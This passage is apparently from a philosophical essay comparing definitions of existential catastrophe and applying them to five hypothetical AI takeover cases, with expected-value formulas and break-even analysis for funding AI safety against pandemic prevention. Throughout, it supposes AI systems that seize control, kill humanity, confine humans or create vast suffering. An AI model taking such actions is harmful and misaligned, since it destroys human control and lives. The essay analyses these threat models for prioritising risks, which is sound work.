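The case for including the AI starts from Ord's rule about new moral agents. We gave rise to the AI by building it, and the rule doesn't require us to approve of what it does. Ord describes a capacity to respond to moral reasons, which the AI could have even if killing eight billion people gives little sign of it. Humans count as moral agents despite a long history of killing one another. If the AI qualifies, it is a successor, and two-fifths of the potential remains in Case 4.

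However, Ord describes our potential as what humanity can achieve through the combined actions of every human, and there are no such actions once all humans are dead. His passage on AI also treats control of the future as what is at stake. One could conclude that potential means whatever humans can still control. The table compares this measure with the others, again assuming that each takeover has a 1% chance of turning out well.

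| Case | Best future still possible | Expected value | Expected value if humanity, including the AI, acts as well as it can | What humans can still steer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Pandemic, no successor | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. AI kills everyone, civilization without value | 1 | 0.01 | 1 | 0 |
| 3. AI in control, humans keep a small share | 1 | 0.06 | 1 | Close to 0 |
| 4. AI kills everyone, much of value remains | 1 | 0.41 | 1 | 0 |
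| 5. AI creates vast suffering | 1 | −0.49 | 1 | Close to 0 |

If the last column is the right one, AI takeover and human extinction are equivalent by definition. Evidence about what an AI would do with the world couldn't change this, because that column doesn't measure it. The 0.4 in Case 4 disappears, and the suffering in Case 5 no longer makes it worse than the pandemic. Even an AI that took power and gave everyone a wonderful life would destroy as much potential as a pandemic that killed everyone.

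Ord's classification counts against treating loss of control as enough for an existential catastrophe, because it has no separate class for loss of control. A world run by a benevolent AI, with flourishing people and a great civilization, isn't extinction, collapse or a dystopia with "little or no value". Ord also explains that, although he describes potential as what humans can achieve, effects on non-humans count as well.

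Control still matters on Ord's view, for a different reason. He argues that if humanity fails, the capacity to push towards what is best or just will vanish from the world. An AI that doesn't respond to moral reasons might produce something valuable by luck, but nobody would be there to notice and correct its mistakes. Control may also be part of what makes a life good, which would explain why he cites the disempowered humans of *With Folded Hands* as an example of a utopia gone terribly wrong. These are reasons to expect less value after a takeover, but they don't make its value zero by definition.

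Aird's clarifications help a little with Case 4. In a footnote, he suggests that it might not be extinction if humanity were "replaced" by a descendant we would be happy to be replaced by, such as digital copies of human minds or a slightly different species that we evolve into. Few people would be happy about Case 4, but it is unclear whether they would object to the successor or to the murders. Some of them might accept the same AI civilization if it had taken over peacefully after the last humans died of old age. The footnote concerns what kind of descendant replaces us and does not address whether it matters how the replacement happens.

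In a harder version of the case, an AI that isn't a moral agent creates huge numbers of happy beings. If those beings can respond to moral reasons, they may count as humanity's indirect descendants. If they are more like contented animals, the universe contains a lot of value but nothing that Ord would call humanity. The simplest fix would be to define an existential catastrophe as the destruction of the universe's potential for value. But then value created by unrelated aliens would count too, so humanity could lose everything without an existential catastrophe if the aliens were doing well enough.

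Most of what Ord wrote fits the reading that an AI's value counts as part of humanity's potential when the AI, or whatever it creates, is a moral agent descended from us. On that reading, his definition doesn't make takeover equivalent to extinction, but classifying a scenario like Case 4 requires knowing what kind of mind took over.

### How much potential has to go

Suppose the AI in Case 4 does qualify, so that 0.4 of humanity's potential remains. Whether that potential has been destroyed depends on how much must be lost. Ord doesn't require complete destruction, although Aird points out that "destruction" could be read that way. Ord includes nearly complete cases, such as a permanent collapse after which only very minor kinds of flourishing are possible. He leaves the thresholds vague, but writes that "the greater part of our potential is gone and very little remains".

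Case 4 would not be an existential catastrophe under Ord's definition, which requires both that the greater part of humanity's potential is gone and that very little remains. Three-fifths is lost in Case 4, which is the greater part, but the remaining two-fifths is more than very little. Aird would make the requirement explicit by defining an existential catastrophe as the destruction of "the vast majority" of humanity's potential. He would call a smaller permanent loss a "non-existential trajectory change", and he stresses that non-existential doesn't mean unimportant.

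Case 3 meets the threshold of "the vast majority", since it destroys 95% of the potential. Ord argues that if our potential greatly exceeds what civilization has achieved so far, locking in the present state would be an existential catastrophe. He compares this to parents choosing not to educate their child, which causes no immediate suffering but may do catastrophic damage to the child's prospects. Humans in an AI's protected reserve could likewise live as well as people do today and still have lost nearly all of their potential.

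Aird has said he doubts that people's estimates of existential risk would change much if the bar were 99% of potential lost rather than 75%. For extinction he is right, because the loss is total. For takeover, it depends on how much potential one expects would remain. Someone who gives takeover a 10% chance, and is sure that any takeover would look like Case 3, would put the existential risk from takeover at 10% with the 75% bar and at zero with the 99% bar.

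Discussing climate change, Ord dates an existential catastrophe to the moment when humanity's potential is destroyed, even if the disaster comes much later, as in the earlier example of the regime and the supervolcano. Suppose an AI takes irreversible control, leaves humans a 0.05 share for two centuries and then kills them, when they could otherwise have kept that share indefinitely. Their extinction destroys all the potential humanity had left, but only a twentieth of what it had before the takeover. It is an existential catastrophe by the first comparison but not by the second, and Ord's wording doesn't specify which to use.

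## The expected-value definition, with numbers

Ord's wording leaves it unclear whether an AI that takes control, leaves humans a 0.05 share and kills them two centuries later has caused one existential catastrophe or two. Under the definition that Cotton-Barratt and Ord proposed five years before *The Precipice*, it has caused two. That definition requires the loss of a large fraction of expected value, and the natural baseline for each event is the expected value just before it. If people expected to keep their share indefinitely, the takeover destroys 95% of the expected value, and the killings destroy the rest.

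### A slight chance of escape

Cotton-Barratt and Ord arrived at this definition by giving humanity a slight chance of escaping from the totalitarian regime in their example. Bostrom's definition then leaves it unclear whether the regime's takeover is an existential catastrophe. If the takeover doesn't count, the definition excludes the kind of event that people who worry about the long-term future want to prevent. If it does count, humanity might still escape later, and the loss of potential would not have been permanent.

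Cotton-Barratt and Ord's diagnosis is that potential "isn't binary". The regime reduces it without eliminating it, and expected value can express by how much. Suppose a good future is worth 1 and any other future is worth 0. If the regime leaves people a 10% chance of a good future, then later closes off that chance, expected value falls from 1 to 0.1 and then to 0. Cotton-Barratt and Ord count each drop as an existential catastrophe because it removes most of the expected value there was at the time.

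An alternative is to define existential catastrophe by how much value an event actually destroys. Greaves considers this reasonable, but nobody could then be sure at the time which events are existential catastrophes. Shortly after a dictatorship used AI to take over the world, people would naturally call the takeover an existential catastrophe, and they would be wrong if the regime collapsed ten years later. This definition also has odd implications for trivial events. If helping a stranger across the road affects who is born later, and one of those people founds a permanent dictatorship, then helping the stranger brought about an enormous loss of value, even though it was harmless in terms of expected value.

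The choice between expected and actual value affects AI takeover because nobody knows what the AI would do with the world. Suppose a takeover has an even chance of leading to Case 2, worth 0, or Case 4, worth 0.4. On average it leaves 0.2, so it destroys 80% of an expected value of 1. If an existential catastrophe has to destroy more than 90% of expected value, this takeover doesn't qualify. If the definition uses actual value instead, the takeover has a 50% chance of qualifying, because only Case 2 passes the 90% threshold.

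### Greaves's formula

The 2015 wording doesn't specify what the loss is a fraction of. Suppose a distant alien civilization has a value of 10, whatever happens on Earth. The expected value of the whole universe is then 11, and human extinction would reduce it to 10, a loss of only 9%. By that count, even extinction would not be an existential catastrophe. Greaves therefore measures losses against the value of humanity's future, which she defines as the amount of value that would disappear if humanity went extinct immediately but painlessly. In the example this is 11 − 10 = 1, and it would be 1 whatever the alien civilization's value. Because this measure is a difference between two values, it also doesn't depend on which outcome is assigned a value of zero.

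Greaves set out her version in 2023, in the paper that the philosophy journal *The Monist* published the following year. An event C is an existential catastrophe if

E[V, p] − E[V, p_C] > α (E[V, p] − E[V, p_X])

where:

- V is the value of each possible way the world could go.
- p is the set of probabilities of those possibilities, given the evidence that a particular person has at a particular time.
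- E[V, p] is the expected value: the average of V, weighted by the probabilities p.
- p_C is what the probabilities become on the supposition that C happens.
- X is the immediate, painless extinction of humanity, and p_X is what the probabilities become on the supposition that X happens.
- α (alpha) is the threshold, a number below 1.

The left side is the drop in expected value that C causes, and the bracket on the right is the drop that painless extinction would cause. Dividing the first by the second gives the fraction lost, and C is an existential catastrophe if this fraction is greater than α. In Case 4, where the expected value starts at 1, the fraction lost is (1 − 0.4) / (1 − 0) = 60%.

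This definition measures a loss as a percentage of the loss from extinction, so extinction always scores 100%. A takeover scores below 100% if the AI's world has some value, 100% if that world is worthless, and more than 100% if it is worse than extinction.

Who is alive and who is in charge affect the score only through V. This is why, in Greaves's footnote, an unfeeling AI could replace humanity without an existential catastrophe if it created many beings with good lives. If the value of those lives added up to 0.9, the fraction lost would be 10%, far below any plausible threshold, even though every human had died. The footnote doesn't cover how likely this is. An unfeeling AI that created no such beings would be Case 2, which scores the same as extinction.

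The comparison also depends on what would follow extinction. Vasco Grilo, in a 2024 commentary on Greaves's paper, argues that another intelligent species would probably evolve. He estimates that if an asteroid like the one that killed the dinosaurs wiped out humanity, there would be only a 0.05% chance that no such species would ever appear. This figure is fragile because it uses the 66 million years since that asteroid as a guide to how long evolution needs, and a single success is weak evidence of how often evolution produces intelligence. Grilo also thinks that a hostile AI would leave any later species almost no chance of controlling the future, which could reverse the ranking of takeover and extinction. Suppose a later species would give the world an expected value of 0.5 after human extinction. Extinction would then destroy only 0.5, and Case 4, which destroys 0.6, would score 120%.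 The test cases avoid this complication by assuming that extinction leaves no successor.

### A catastrophe and the discovery of one

There is more than one way to suppose that an event happens, and Greaves illustrates the difference with a case she calls "Secret lock-in". A dictatorship takes over the world, and life becomes grim for most people, who organize a resistance and reasonably hope to win. AI technology has in fact made the regime permanent, but at first only its inner circle knows this. Later, everyone finds out. Intuitively, the takeover was the existential catastrophe, and the discovery only informed people of it.

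Suppose that before the discovery, people thought there was a 20% chance that the regime was permanent. If the future is worth 0 under a permanent regime and 1 under a temporary one, its expected value was 0.8. One way to suppose the discovery happens is *conditioning*, which means keeping only the possibilities in which people make the discovery and scaling up their probabilities to total 1. People would rarely find compelling evidence of a permanent regime unless the regime was permanent, so the expected value drops to nearly 0 and the discovery counts as an existential catastrophe.

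Greaves prefers *imaging*, which means asking what would follow if the discovery happened but its causes stayed the same. If the regime is temporary, it stays temporary, and people have found misleading evidence. The chance of a permanent regime is still 20%, so expected value is still 0.8 and the discovery isn't a catastrophe. She admits that accepting the other verdict would do no obvious harm, since it wouldn't lead anyone to use resources badly.

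Cotton-Barratt and Ord faced the same problem in an online discussion of their report. A commenter pointed out that if people thought a comet strike was unlikely and then learned that it was nearly certain, the discovery would itself be an existential catastrophe. Another objected that people could apparently avoid such catastrophes by not looking into existential risks. One of the report's authors replied that they had specified objective probabilities to rule this out, and suggested imagining the probabilities of an outside observer who is well informed but not perfectly informed. Greaves also considers a definition based on objective chances, such as the chance of nuclear war in the Cuban Missile Crisis, which President Kennedy put at between one in three and even. Her main worry is that the chances depend on whether one describes the world in terms of physics, biology or politics, and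 that it isn't clear which to use.

The choice between imaging and conditioning could matter for AI if a system took control long before anyone noticed. With imaging, the existential catastrophe happens when the AI takes control, but with conditioning, exposing the takeover would also count as one, even if exposure gave people their best chance of reversing it.

### Losses that don't last

Greaves's preferred definition also requires the loss to be permanent. She considers a sadist who creates an astronomical number of people this century, more than are expected to live after 2200, and tortures them for their whole lives. The victims have no descendants, the sadist dies, and everything returns to normal after 2200, yet this could reduce expected value by as much as extinction would. Greaves calls the case unrealistic and suggests a definition might exclude it to keep attention on the dangers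 people actually face.

An AI takeover could follow the same pattern, with a century of immense suffering and then a full recovery. The permanence condition would exclude it even if, like Case 5, it destroyed 150% as much value as extinction would. So an event that meets the definition isn't necessarily worse than one that fails it.

A regime that people have a slight chance of escaping can still meet the permanence condition, because Greaves understands permanence in terms of *expected* welfare, which has to be lower across the whole of humanity's future. Suppose people have a 1% chance of overthrowing the regime, and life under it is worth nothing. When the regime takes over, expected welfare in the year 3000, or any other distant year, falls to about a hundredth of what it was. The loss is permanent in her sense even if people later escape.

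### The five cases and the threshold

Greaves leaves α vague on purpose because she thinks the concept itself is vague. She suggests 90% but considers 50% reasonable too. If everyone expects a good future beforehand, so that expected value starts at 1, Cases 1 and 2 lose 100% of it, Case 3 loses 95%, Case 4 loses 60% and Case 5 loses 150%. All five cases are therefore existential catastrophes if α is 50%, and all except Case 4 are if α is 90%.

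An earlier wording of the 2015 definition may have been more specific. Commenters at the time quoted it as the loss of "most expected value", which would set α at 0.5 and include Case 4. The published report uses "a large fraction", which is consistent with either threshold.

Case 3 resembles an example in *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), which argues that people who care about the long-term future should not focus only on existential risk. In the example, a misaligned superintelligence creates a future of almost no value but conserves humans "as we have done with giant pandas". The paper counts this as an existential catastrophe. But with α at 0.9, Case 3 only just qualifies, because the fraction lost falls below 90% if the surviving humans have slightly more than a 5% chance of regaining control and building a good future.

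With α at 0.5, the label covers losses ranging from 60% of the future's value (Case 4) to 150% (Case 5). Raising α to 0.9 excludes Case 4, even though it destroys most of the future's value, and leaves the upper end of the range unchanged. *Beyond Existential Risk* asks why, once we include catastrophes other than extinction, we should consider only "drastic" losses. Anyone who knows the fraction lost can already tell whether it exceeds α, so the label adds no information.

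The fraction doesn't distinguish a certain outcome from a gamble with the same average. Suppose a takeover has a 60% chance of leading to a good future and a 40% chance of leading to Case 5. The expected value after the takeover is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−0.5) = 0.4, the same as in Case 4. Many people would much prefer a certain 0.4 to a gamble with a 40% chance of vast suffering. Greaves allows for this by letting anyone who rejects expected value use their own way of evaluating uncertain prospects in the formula.

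A commenter in the 2015 discussion objected that a very valuable but improbable outcome would skew expected value, so an event that merely ruled it out would count as a catastrophe. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a future worth 1,000 and a 99% chance of one worth 1, for an expected value of 10.99. An AI that took over and guaranteed everyone the future worth 1 would destroy 91% of this, although people would get just what they were almost certain to get anyway. Someone replied that this is exactly the situation Bostrom has in mind, with a small chance of settling the galaxy that accounts for much of the expected value, and on that view losing the chance is a catastrophe.

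### When people already expect a takeover

The scores for the five cases assume that the event comes as a complete surprise. Suppose instead that people already thought Case 4 had a probability of *q* and otherwise expected a good future. Expected value beforehand was (1 − *q*) × 1 + *q* × 0.4 = 1 − 0.6*q*. The takeover reduces it to 0.4, so the fraction lost is

(0.6 − 0.6*q*) / (1 − 0.6*q*).

The fraction of expected value lost in Case 4 is 57% when *q* is 0.1 and only 23% when *q* is 0.8. Once *q* exceeds one third, the fraction falls below 50%, and Case 4 is no longer an existential catastrophe even at the lower threshold. The fraction lost to extinction doesn't depend on *q* in this way. If people thought the pandemic in Case 1 had a probability of *q*, expected value was 1 − *q*, and the pandemic destroys all of it.

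The table gives the fraction lost in each case, with *q* as the probability that people had already assigned to that case.

| Case | *q* = 0 | *q* = 0.1 | *q* = 0.5 | *q* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Pandemic, no successor | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2. AI kills everyone, civilization without value | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3. AI in control, humans keep a small share | 95% | 94% | 90.5% | 79% |
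| 4. AI kills everyone, much of value remains | 60% | 57% | 43% | 23% |
| 5. AI creates vast suffering | 150% | 159% | 300% | No meaningful score |

Like the pandemic, Case 2 scores 100% throughout because it leaves nothing of value. The scores fall only for takeovers that leave something of value, so Cases 3 and 4 can stop being existential catastrophes simply because people expect them.

By contrast, the more people expect vast suffering, the larger the loss from Case 5 looks relative to extinction, because they think extinction would destroy less value. When *q* is 0.8, expected value is already −0.2, so extinction would be an improvement and the formula no longer classifies it as an existential catastrophe. Extinction is guaranteed to count as one only if people expect the future to be better than extinction, as Greaves assumes.

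Greaves makes a similar point about outcomes that are already close to certain. Some developments, such as settling space, would make the future much better, although a future without them would still be much better than extinction. Failure to achieve such a development can be an existential catastrophe if success and failure are both reasonably likely, but not if failure is already almost certain, because expected value then hardly changes when it happens. Case 4 has the same structure, with avoiding the takeover as the success. But Greaves discusses probabilities very close to 1, whereas Case 4 drops below the 50% threshold once the probability of takeover exceeds one third.

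As a result, two people can agree about everything that would happen after a takeover and still disagree about whether it would be an existential catastrophe. With α at 0.5, Case 4 oddly counts as one for someone who gives it a 10% chance but not for someone who gives it an 80% chance. Lowering its probability by one percentage point adds 0.006 to expected value on either estimate, so both people have the same reason to prevent it.

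Other dangers can also change the classification. If humanity has a 50% chance of destroying itself anyway, expected value is 0.5, and a takeover that leaves 0.4 destroys only a fifth of it. If that chance is above 60%, the same takeover increases expected value. Arepo (2022), in *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions*, raises a related problem. On some assumptions, the risk of early extinction already makes the expected value of the future low, so if an "unrecoverable" state is one with a low probability of success, humanity might already be in one.

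A gradual takeover might never include an existential catastrophe. Suppose that each of ten events raises the probability of Case 4 by ten percentage points. Each event reduces expected value by 0.06, at most about 13% of what remains. Together they reduce it from 1 to 0.4, but no single event comes close to either threshold. Convergence Analysis quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who describes a failure of this kind in which "there may not be any discrete point" when people agree that things have gone wrong.

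One could solve this by measuring the whole loss from a fixed earlier date. Greaves suggests something similar for catastrophes that have already happened. If a permanent dictatorship took over in 2010 and everyone has known it since, then supposing in 2023 that it took over doesn't change the expected value of the future, so the fraction lost is zero. She proposes using the probabilities from before the takeover instead. For a gradual AI takeover, we would have to use the probabilities from before people began to expect it. But someone would have to choose the date, and the choice could determine whether the takeover counts as an existential catastrophe.

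### Is potential the same as expected value?

Greaves claims that potential, properly understood, is expected value. When expected value starts at 1 and the AI's civilization counts towards humanity's potential, the definitions based on potential and expected value give the same results for the five cases. They seem to give different results when people expect a takeover. Suppose humans are still in control but there is an 80% chance of Case 4, so expected value is 0.52. If potential is expected value, almost half of it has already gone, though it would be natural to say that humanity still has all its potential and will probably lose much of it. When the takeover happens, it destroys three-fifths of humanity's potential in the ordinary sense, but only 23% of the remaining expected value.

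In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) describe a stable global totalitarian regime that people could overthrow but almost certainly won't. They write that humanity would keep its "potential" but lose most of its expected value. They contrast this with Ord's definition, but the contrast is questionable because Ord explicitly includes cases with a remote chance of recovery. Still, the example suggests that Greaves is recommending a meaning for "potential" rather than reporting the one everyone uses.

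Her definition handles a slight chance of escape correctly, but under it, whether a takeover is an existential catastrophe depends partly on how likely people thought it was. MacAskill and Moorhouse also use probabilities, but their scale doesn't shrink as people become more pessimistic. For a broader category of important developments, they compare changes in expected value with the difference in value between painless extinction and a civilization in which everyone is perfectly moral and works together to produce the best outcome. Extinction no longer always scores 100% on this scale. If extinction were worth 0, the best civilization 10 and the expected future 1, extinction would score only 10%.

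The final table compares Bostrom's and Ord's definitions with the expected-value definition. In the table, "humanity" means Earth-originating intelligent life, which is Bostrom's official meaning, and the last three columns assume that expected value starts at 1.

| Case | Bostrom (2013) | Ord (2020) | Fraction lost | Expected value, α = 0.5 | Expected value, α = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Pandemic, no successor | Yes: extinction | Yes: extinction | 100% | Yes | Yes |
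| 2. AI kills everyone, civilization without value | Yes: flawed realization | Yes: extinction or dystopia | 100% | Yes | Yes |
| 3. AI in control, humans keep a small share | Yes: flawed realization | Yes: dystopia | 95% | Yes | Yes |
| 4. AI kills everyone, much of value remains | Probably not, but yes if "humanity" means the human species | No if the AI or its creations count as humanity, otherwise yes | 60% | Yes, but no if people already gave it a chance above one third | No |
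| 5. AI creates vast suffering | Yes: flawed realization | Yes: dystopia, or extinction if nobody survives | 150% | Yes | Yes |

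## How a shared category changes the ranking of risks

Cases 1, 2, 3 and 5 are existential catastrophes under all of these definitions. Ranking risks purely by the probability of an existential catastrophe, as under Bostrom's maxipok rule, therefore gives the same weight to a pandemic that kills everyone and a takeover that creates vast suffering. Whether this leads to bad decisions depends on how much value a takeover would leave and how much people can reduce each risk.

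### The break-even point

Suppose a funder must choose between an AI safety programme that would cut the probability of a takeover by 0.2 percentage points and a pandemic programme that would cut the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points. If the funder counts both outcomes simply as existential catastrophes, the AI safety programme is twice as good.

If the funder counts value instead, preventing the pandemic saves a whole good future, worth 1. Preventing the takeover saves only 1 − *r*, where *r* is the residual value and 1 − *r* is Greaves's fraction lost when expected value starts at 1. In hundredths of a good future, the pandemic programme gains 0.1 and the AI safety programme gains 0.2 × (1 − *r*). If takeovers look like Case 3, the AI safety programme gains 0.19 and is far ahead, whereas in Case 4 its lead was small. The programmes gain the same amount when *r* is 0.5,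 and above that the funder should choose the pandemic programme.

More generally, let *t* be the cut in takeover risk and *x* the cut in extinction risk. The gains are equal when *t*(1 − *r*) = *x*, so the break-even point is

*r* = 1 − *x*/*t*.

The break-even point is 1 minus the ratio of the cut in extinction risk to the cut in takeover risk. When the extinction cut is larger, the break-even point is negative, so the funder should prefer the AI safety programme only if takeovers are worse than extinction. If the pandemic programme's cut were twice as large, for example, *r* would have to be below −1, and even in Case 5 it is only −0.5.

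This simple version assumes that a world that escapes the pandemic is safe, when it might go on to suffer a takeover. If the probability of that is *q*, averting extinction is worth 1 − *q*(1 − *r*) instead of 1, and the break-even point becomes

*r* = 1 − *x*/(*t* + *qx*).

With *q* at 0.1, the break-even point in the example moves from 0.5 to about 0.52. The table gives it for other values.

| Takeover cut ÷ extinction cut | Break-even *r*, *q* = 0 | *q* = 0.1 | *q* = 0.5 |
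|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| 1.5 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The correction matters most when the two cuts are similar. If the cuts are equal and *q* is 0.5, preventing takeover is better unless *r* is above 0.33, because a world that avoids the pandemic still has a 50% chance of takeover.

A world that avoids takeover isn't necessarily safe either, because the humans in charge might later destroy themselves in a way that an AI civilization would not. Suppose humans would face a further 10% chance of extinction after the period of AI risk, and an AI civilization would face none. Preventing a takeover then saves 0.9 − *r*. With *q* at 0.1, a world saved from the pandemic is worth 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1*r*, and the break-even point in the example falls to 0.47. The two corrections roughly cancel here, but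 they wouldn't if one danger were much larger than the other.

The calculation also assumes that the programmes cost the same, that neither affects the other's risk, and that worlds saved from a pandemic are no more prone to takeover than others. The last assumption could easily be wrong, because a society careless enough to nearly kill itself with an engineered virus may also be careless with AI, which would raise *q* in the worlds the pandemic programme saves.

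The cuts also have to be measured in percentage points. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, points out that "a 20% reduction" can mean a fall from 10% to 8% or from 30% to 10%. Halving a 0.2% risk of extinction sounds more impressive than cutting a 10% risk of takeover by a fiftieth, but in the example the first cut is 0.1 points and the second is 0.2 points.

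### When the calculation treats every risk as extinction

The other dangers humanity faces can matter much more than they do in the table. Thorstad reworks Millett and Snyder-Beattie's analysis of the value of preventing catastrophic pandemics. They consider spending $250 billion to reduce biological risk by 1% of its current level, and assume humanity would otherwise have ten billion people for a million years. Thorstad adds a 20% chance per century of an existential catastrophe from all causes, which is close to what many people who work on these risks believe. Humanity can then expect about four more centuries on average, instead of ten thousand. In one version of the model, the cost of saving a year of life rises from $18–$50 to $7,100–$20,000. If the background risk is only 1% per century, the cost hardly changes.

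Thorstad models all existential risks as risks of human extinction and assumes that nothing of value follows. He does this because many of the estimates he criticizes do the same, because on many views little value may remain after other existential catastrophes, and because including those catastrophes would complicate the model. He invites readers to treat his conclusions as applying only to extinction.

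For AI takeover, this simplification amounts to setting *r* at 0. If some of the 20% is the risk of takeover by an AI whose civilization lasts and has value, a world saved from a pandemic keeps part of its value even if such a takeover follows, so preventing pandemics would be worth more than Thorstad's revised figures suggest. It would be worth less than they suggest if those takeovers looked like Case 5. A shared category can therefore distort the estimated value of preventing a pandemic, even when the calculation doesn't compare pandemics with AI.

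A narrower category can lead to the opposite error. *Beyond Existential Risk* considers a rule of maximizing the probability that human-originating civilization survives, which might appeal to someone who thinks only extinction has lasting effects. The paper notes that this rule would not lead to work on AI alignment, the effort to give AI the goals people intend, because that civilization would continue even if AI killed everyone. In the break-even formula, someone who follows this rule treats *r* as 1, while someone who counts every takeover as an existential catastrophe treats it as 0.

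The difference also matters for actions that reduce one risk and increase the other. Suppose faster AI development would improve defences against pandemics, cutting the risk of extinction by 0.1 points but raising the risk of takeover by 0.12. The total probability of existential catastrophe rises, so maxipok counts against faster development. The change in value, leaving out the corrections above, is 0.1 − 0.12(1 − *r*), which is positive if *r* is above about 0.17.

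### Extinction may leave some value

The value of 0 used so far for extinction assumes that nothing of value follows it. But another intelligent species might evolve on Earth, or civilizations from elsewhere might use the stars that humanity would have settled. Bostrom thinks the evolution of such a species is "very far from certain", while Grilo thinks it is likely. If extinction leaves some value, the value that remains after a takeover has to be measured from that level instead of from 0.

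Take an absolute scale on which 0 is a universe where nobody ever uses our share of the resources, and 1 is a good human future. If a takeover leaves 0.3 and extinction leaves 0.2, then

*r* = (0.3 − 0.2) / (1 − 0.2) = 0.125.

Using 0.3 as *r* could reverse a decision. If the AI safety programme cuts takeover risk by 0.12 points and the pandemic programme cuts extinction risk by 0.1, an *r* of 0.3 gives a gain of 0.084 for AI safety and 0.1 for the pandemic programme, so the pandemic programme looks better. But preventing extinction now saves only 0.8 on the absolute scale, so the pandemic programme gains 0.08, slightly less than the AI safety programme's 0.084. The table keeps the value left after a takeover at 0.3 and varies the value left after extinction.

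| Value after extinction (absolute scale) | Value after takeover (absolute scale) | *r* | Takeover cut needed to match an extinction cut of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.143 |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.125 | 0.114 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.4 | 0.071 |

In the last row, the takeover is worse than extinction although the AI's civilization is just as valuable as in the first row.

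A short forum post, *Alien colonization of Earth's impact the the [sic] relative importance of reducing different existential risks*, applies this reasoning to aliens. It argues that things humans value, such as fun and learning, exist because they helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, so aliens might have evolved to value them too. If aliens would make good use of the space we left empty, human extinction is less bad than it seems. But a rogue AI could keep them out, so the post concludes that more of the available effort should go to reducing such risks.

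A reply to the post cites the researcher Lukas Finnveden's estimate that other civilizations would eventually settle about 70% of the space humanity could reach first if we weren't there. The other 30% would stay empty. If their civilizations were as good as ours, extinction would destroy only 0.3 on the absolute scale. A takeover like Case 2 that permanently excluded them would destroy the full 1, making it about 3.3 times as bad. Even Case 4, which would destroy 0.6, would be twice as bad as extinction.

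These ratios depend heavily on what the aliens are like. If their civilizations were worth half as much as ours, extinction would destroy 0.65, and Case 2 would be only about 1.5 times as bad. The post calls its evolutionary argument weak, and evolution has also produced sadism in humans. The ratios also depend on the AI holding its territory. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives some reasons why it might, although the paper is discussing how rival groups could divide up space, not conflict with aliens. Distances between stars are enormous, attackers would struggle to hit targets light-years away, and defenders could surround themselves with dust or threaten to destroy whatever the attackers wanted. If an AI left the aliens as much room as an empty Earth would, the aliens' value would be the same after a takeover as after extinction, so it would not affect the comparison.

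*Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations*, the opening post of a series on the same subject, extends the argument with two hypotheses: that spacefaring civilizations will claim most resources whether or not humanity produces one, and that a human one would create about as much value as the others. If both are true, human extinction would only slightly reduce the total value created in the universe. The post suggests that people concerned with the long-term future might then shift their effort from preventing extinction to ensuring that AI is aligned if humanity does expand into space. Both hypotheses are extremely uncertain, and anyone who gives special weight to humanity's own survival has a reason to prevent extinction even if both are true.

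### Some takeovers are worse than others

A single average for *r* can hide large differences between takeovers. Suppose that if a takeover happens, it has a 60% chance of looking like Case 2, 20% like Case 3, 15% like Case 4 and 5% like Case 5. The average residual value is

0.6 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.15 × 0.4 + 0.05 × (−0.5) = 0.045.

These weights are invented, but they show how the average can mislead. At 0.045, takeover ranks almost level with extinction, so a funder could value preventing a percentage point of either about equally. The funder could also wrongly assume that every takeover is about as bad as extinction, and overlook the value of making takeovers less bad. Turning all the Case 5 takeovers into Case 2 would raise the average by 0.025. If the overall chance of takeover is 10%, that adds 0.0025 to the expected value of the future. The AI safety programme from the first example,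 which prevents 0.2 percentage points of takeover, adds only 0.002 × 0.955, or about 0.0019.

A rule that counts only avoided catastrophes assigns no value to turning Case 5 into Case 2, and it overstates the benefit of moving an outcome out of the category. If Case 4 falls outside the category, turning a Case 2 takeover into a Case 4 takeover counts as much as preventing the takeover, although the gain is 0.4 rather than 1.

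*Beyond Existential Risk* makes a similar criticism of maxipok, mostly about futures that *avoid* existential catastrophe. In its example, governments can form a strong world government that would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century from 1% to 0%, but would also make society more authoritarian and less diverse, reducing the value of the future by 5%. Under maxipok, governments should form it. But if survival without the world government is worth 1 and extinction is worth 0, forming it lowers expected value from 0.99 to 0.95.

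The paper divides the effect of an action into two parts. "Existential impact" is the value gained by making an existential catastrophe less likely, and "trajectory impact" is the value gained by improving the future if no such catastrophe occurs. If *P* is the probability of avoiding catastrophe and *K* is the expected value of the future when it is avoided, the total effect of going from a baseline *b* to an action *a* is

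(*P*ₐ − *P*_b) × *K*_b + *P*ₐ × (*K*ₐ − *K*_b).

For the world government, existential impact is 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 and trajectory impact is 1 × (−0.05) = −0.05, a net loss of 0.04. Neither part includes an action that makes a catastrophe less bad. To cover such actions, let *R* be the average value after an existential catastrophe. The existential impact becomes (*P*ₐ − *P*_b) × (*K*_b − *R*_b), and the formula needs a third term:

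(1 − *P*ₐ) × (*R*ₐ − *R*_b).

Turning Case 5 into Case 2 leaves *P* and *K* unchanged, so its whole benefit of 0.1 × 0.025 = 0.0025 comes from this term. The paper does recognize the possibility elsewhere, when it discusses theories that limit how good a future can be but not how bad. It says that the best action might then be to make some very bad futures less bad.

It is unclear whether anyone could do this in practice. Forethought's *Project Ideas* (2024) suggests research that might help if people fail to keep AI under control. One aim is to avoid AI with spiteful preferences, meaning AI that wants to frustrate what others want. Training only on zero-sum games might make such preferences more likely. Avoiding them would make Case 5 less likely. Another aim is to make AI care enough about people to leave them a small utopia, even if it uses most of the universe for its own ends. This would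 turn some Case 2 takeovers into Case 3.

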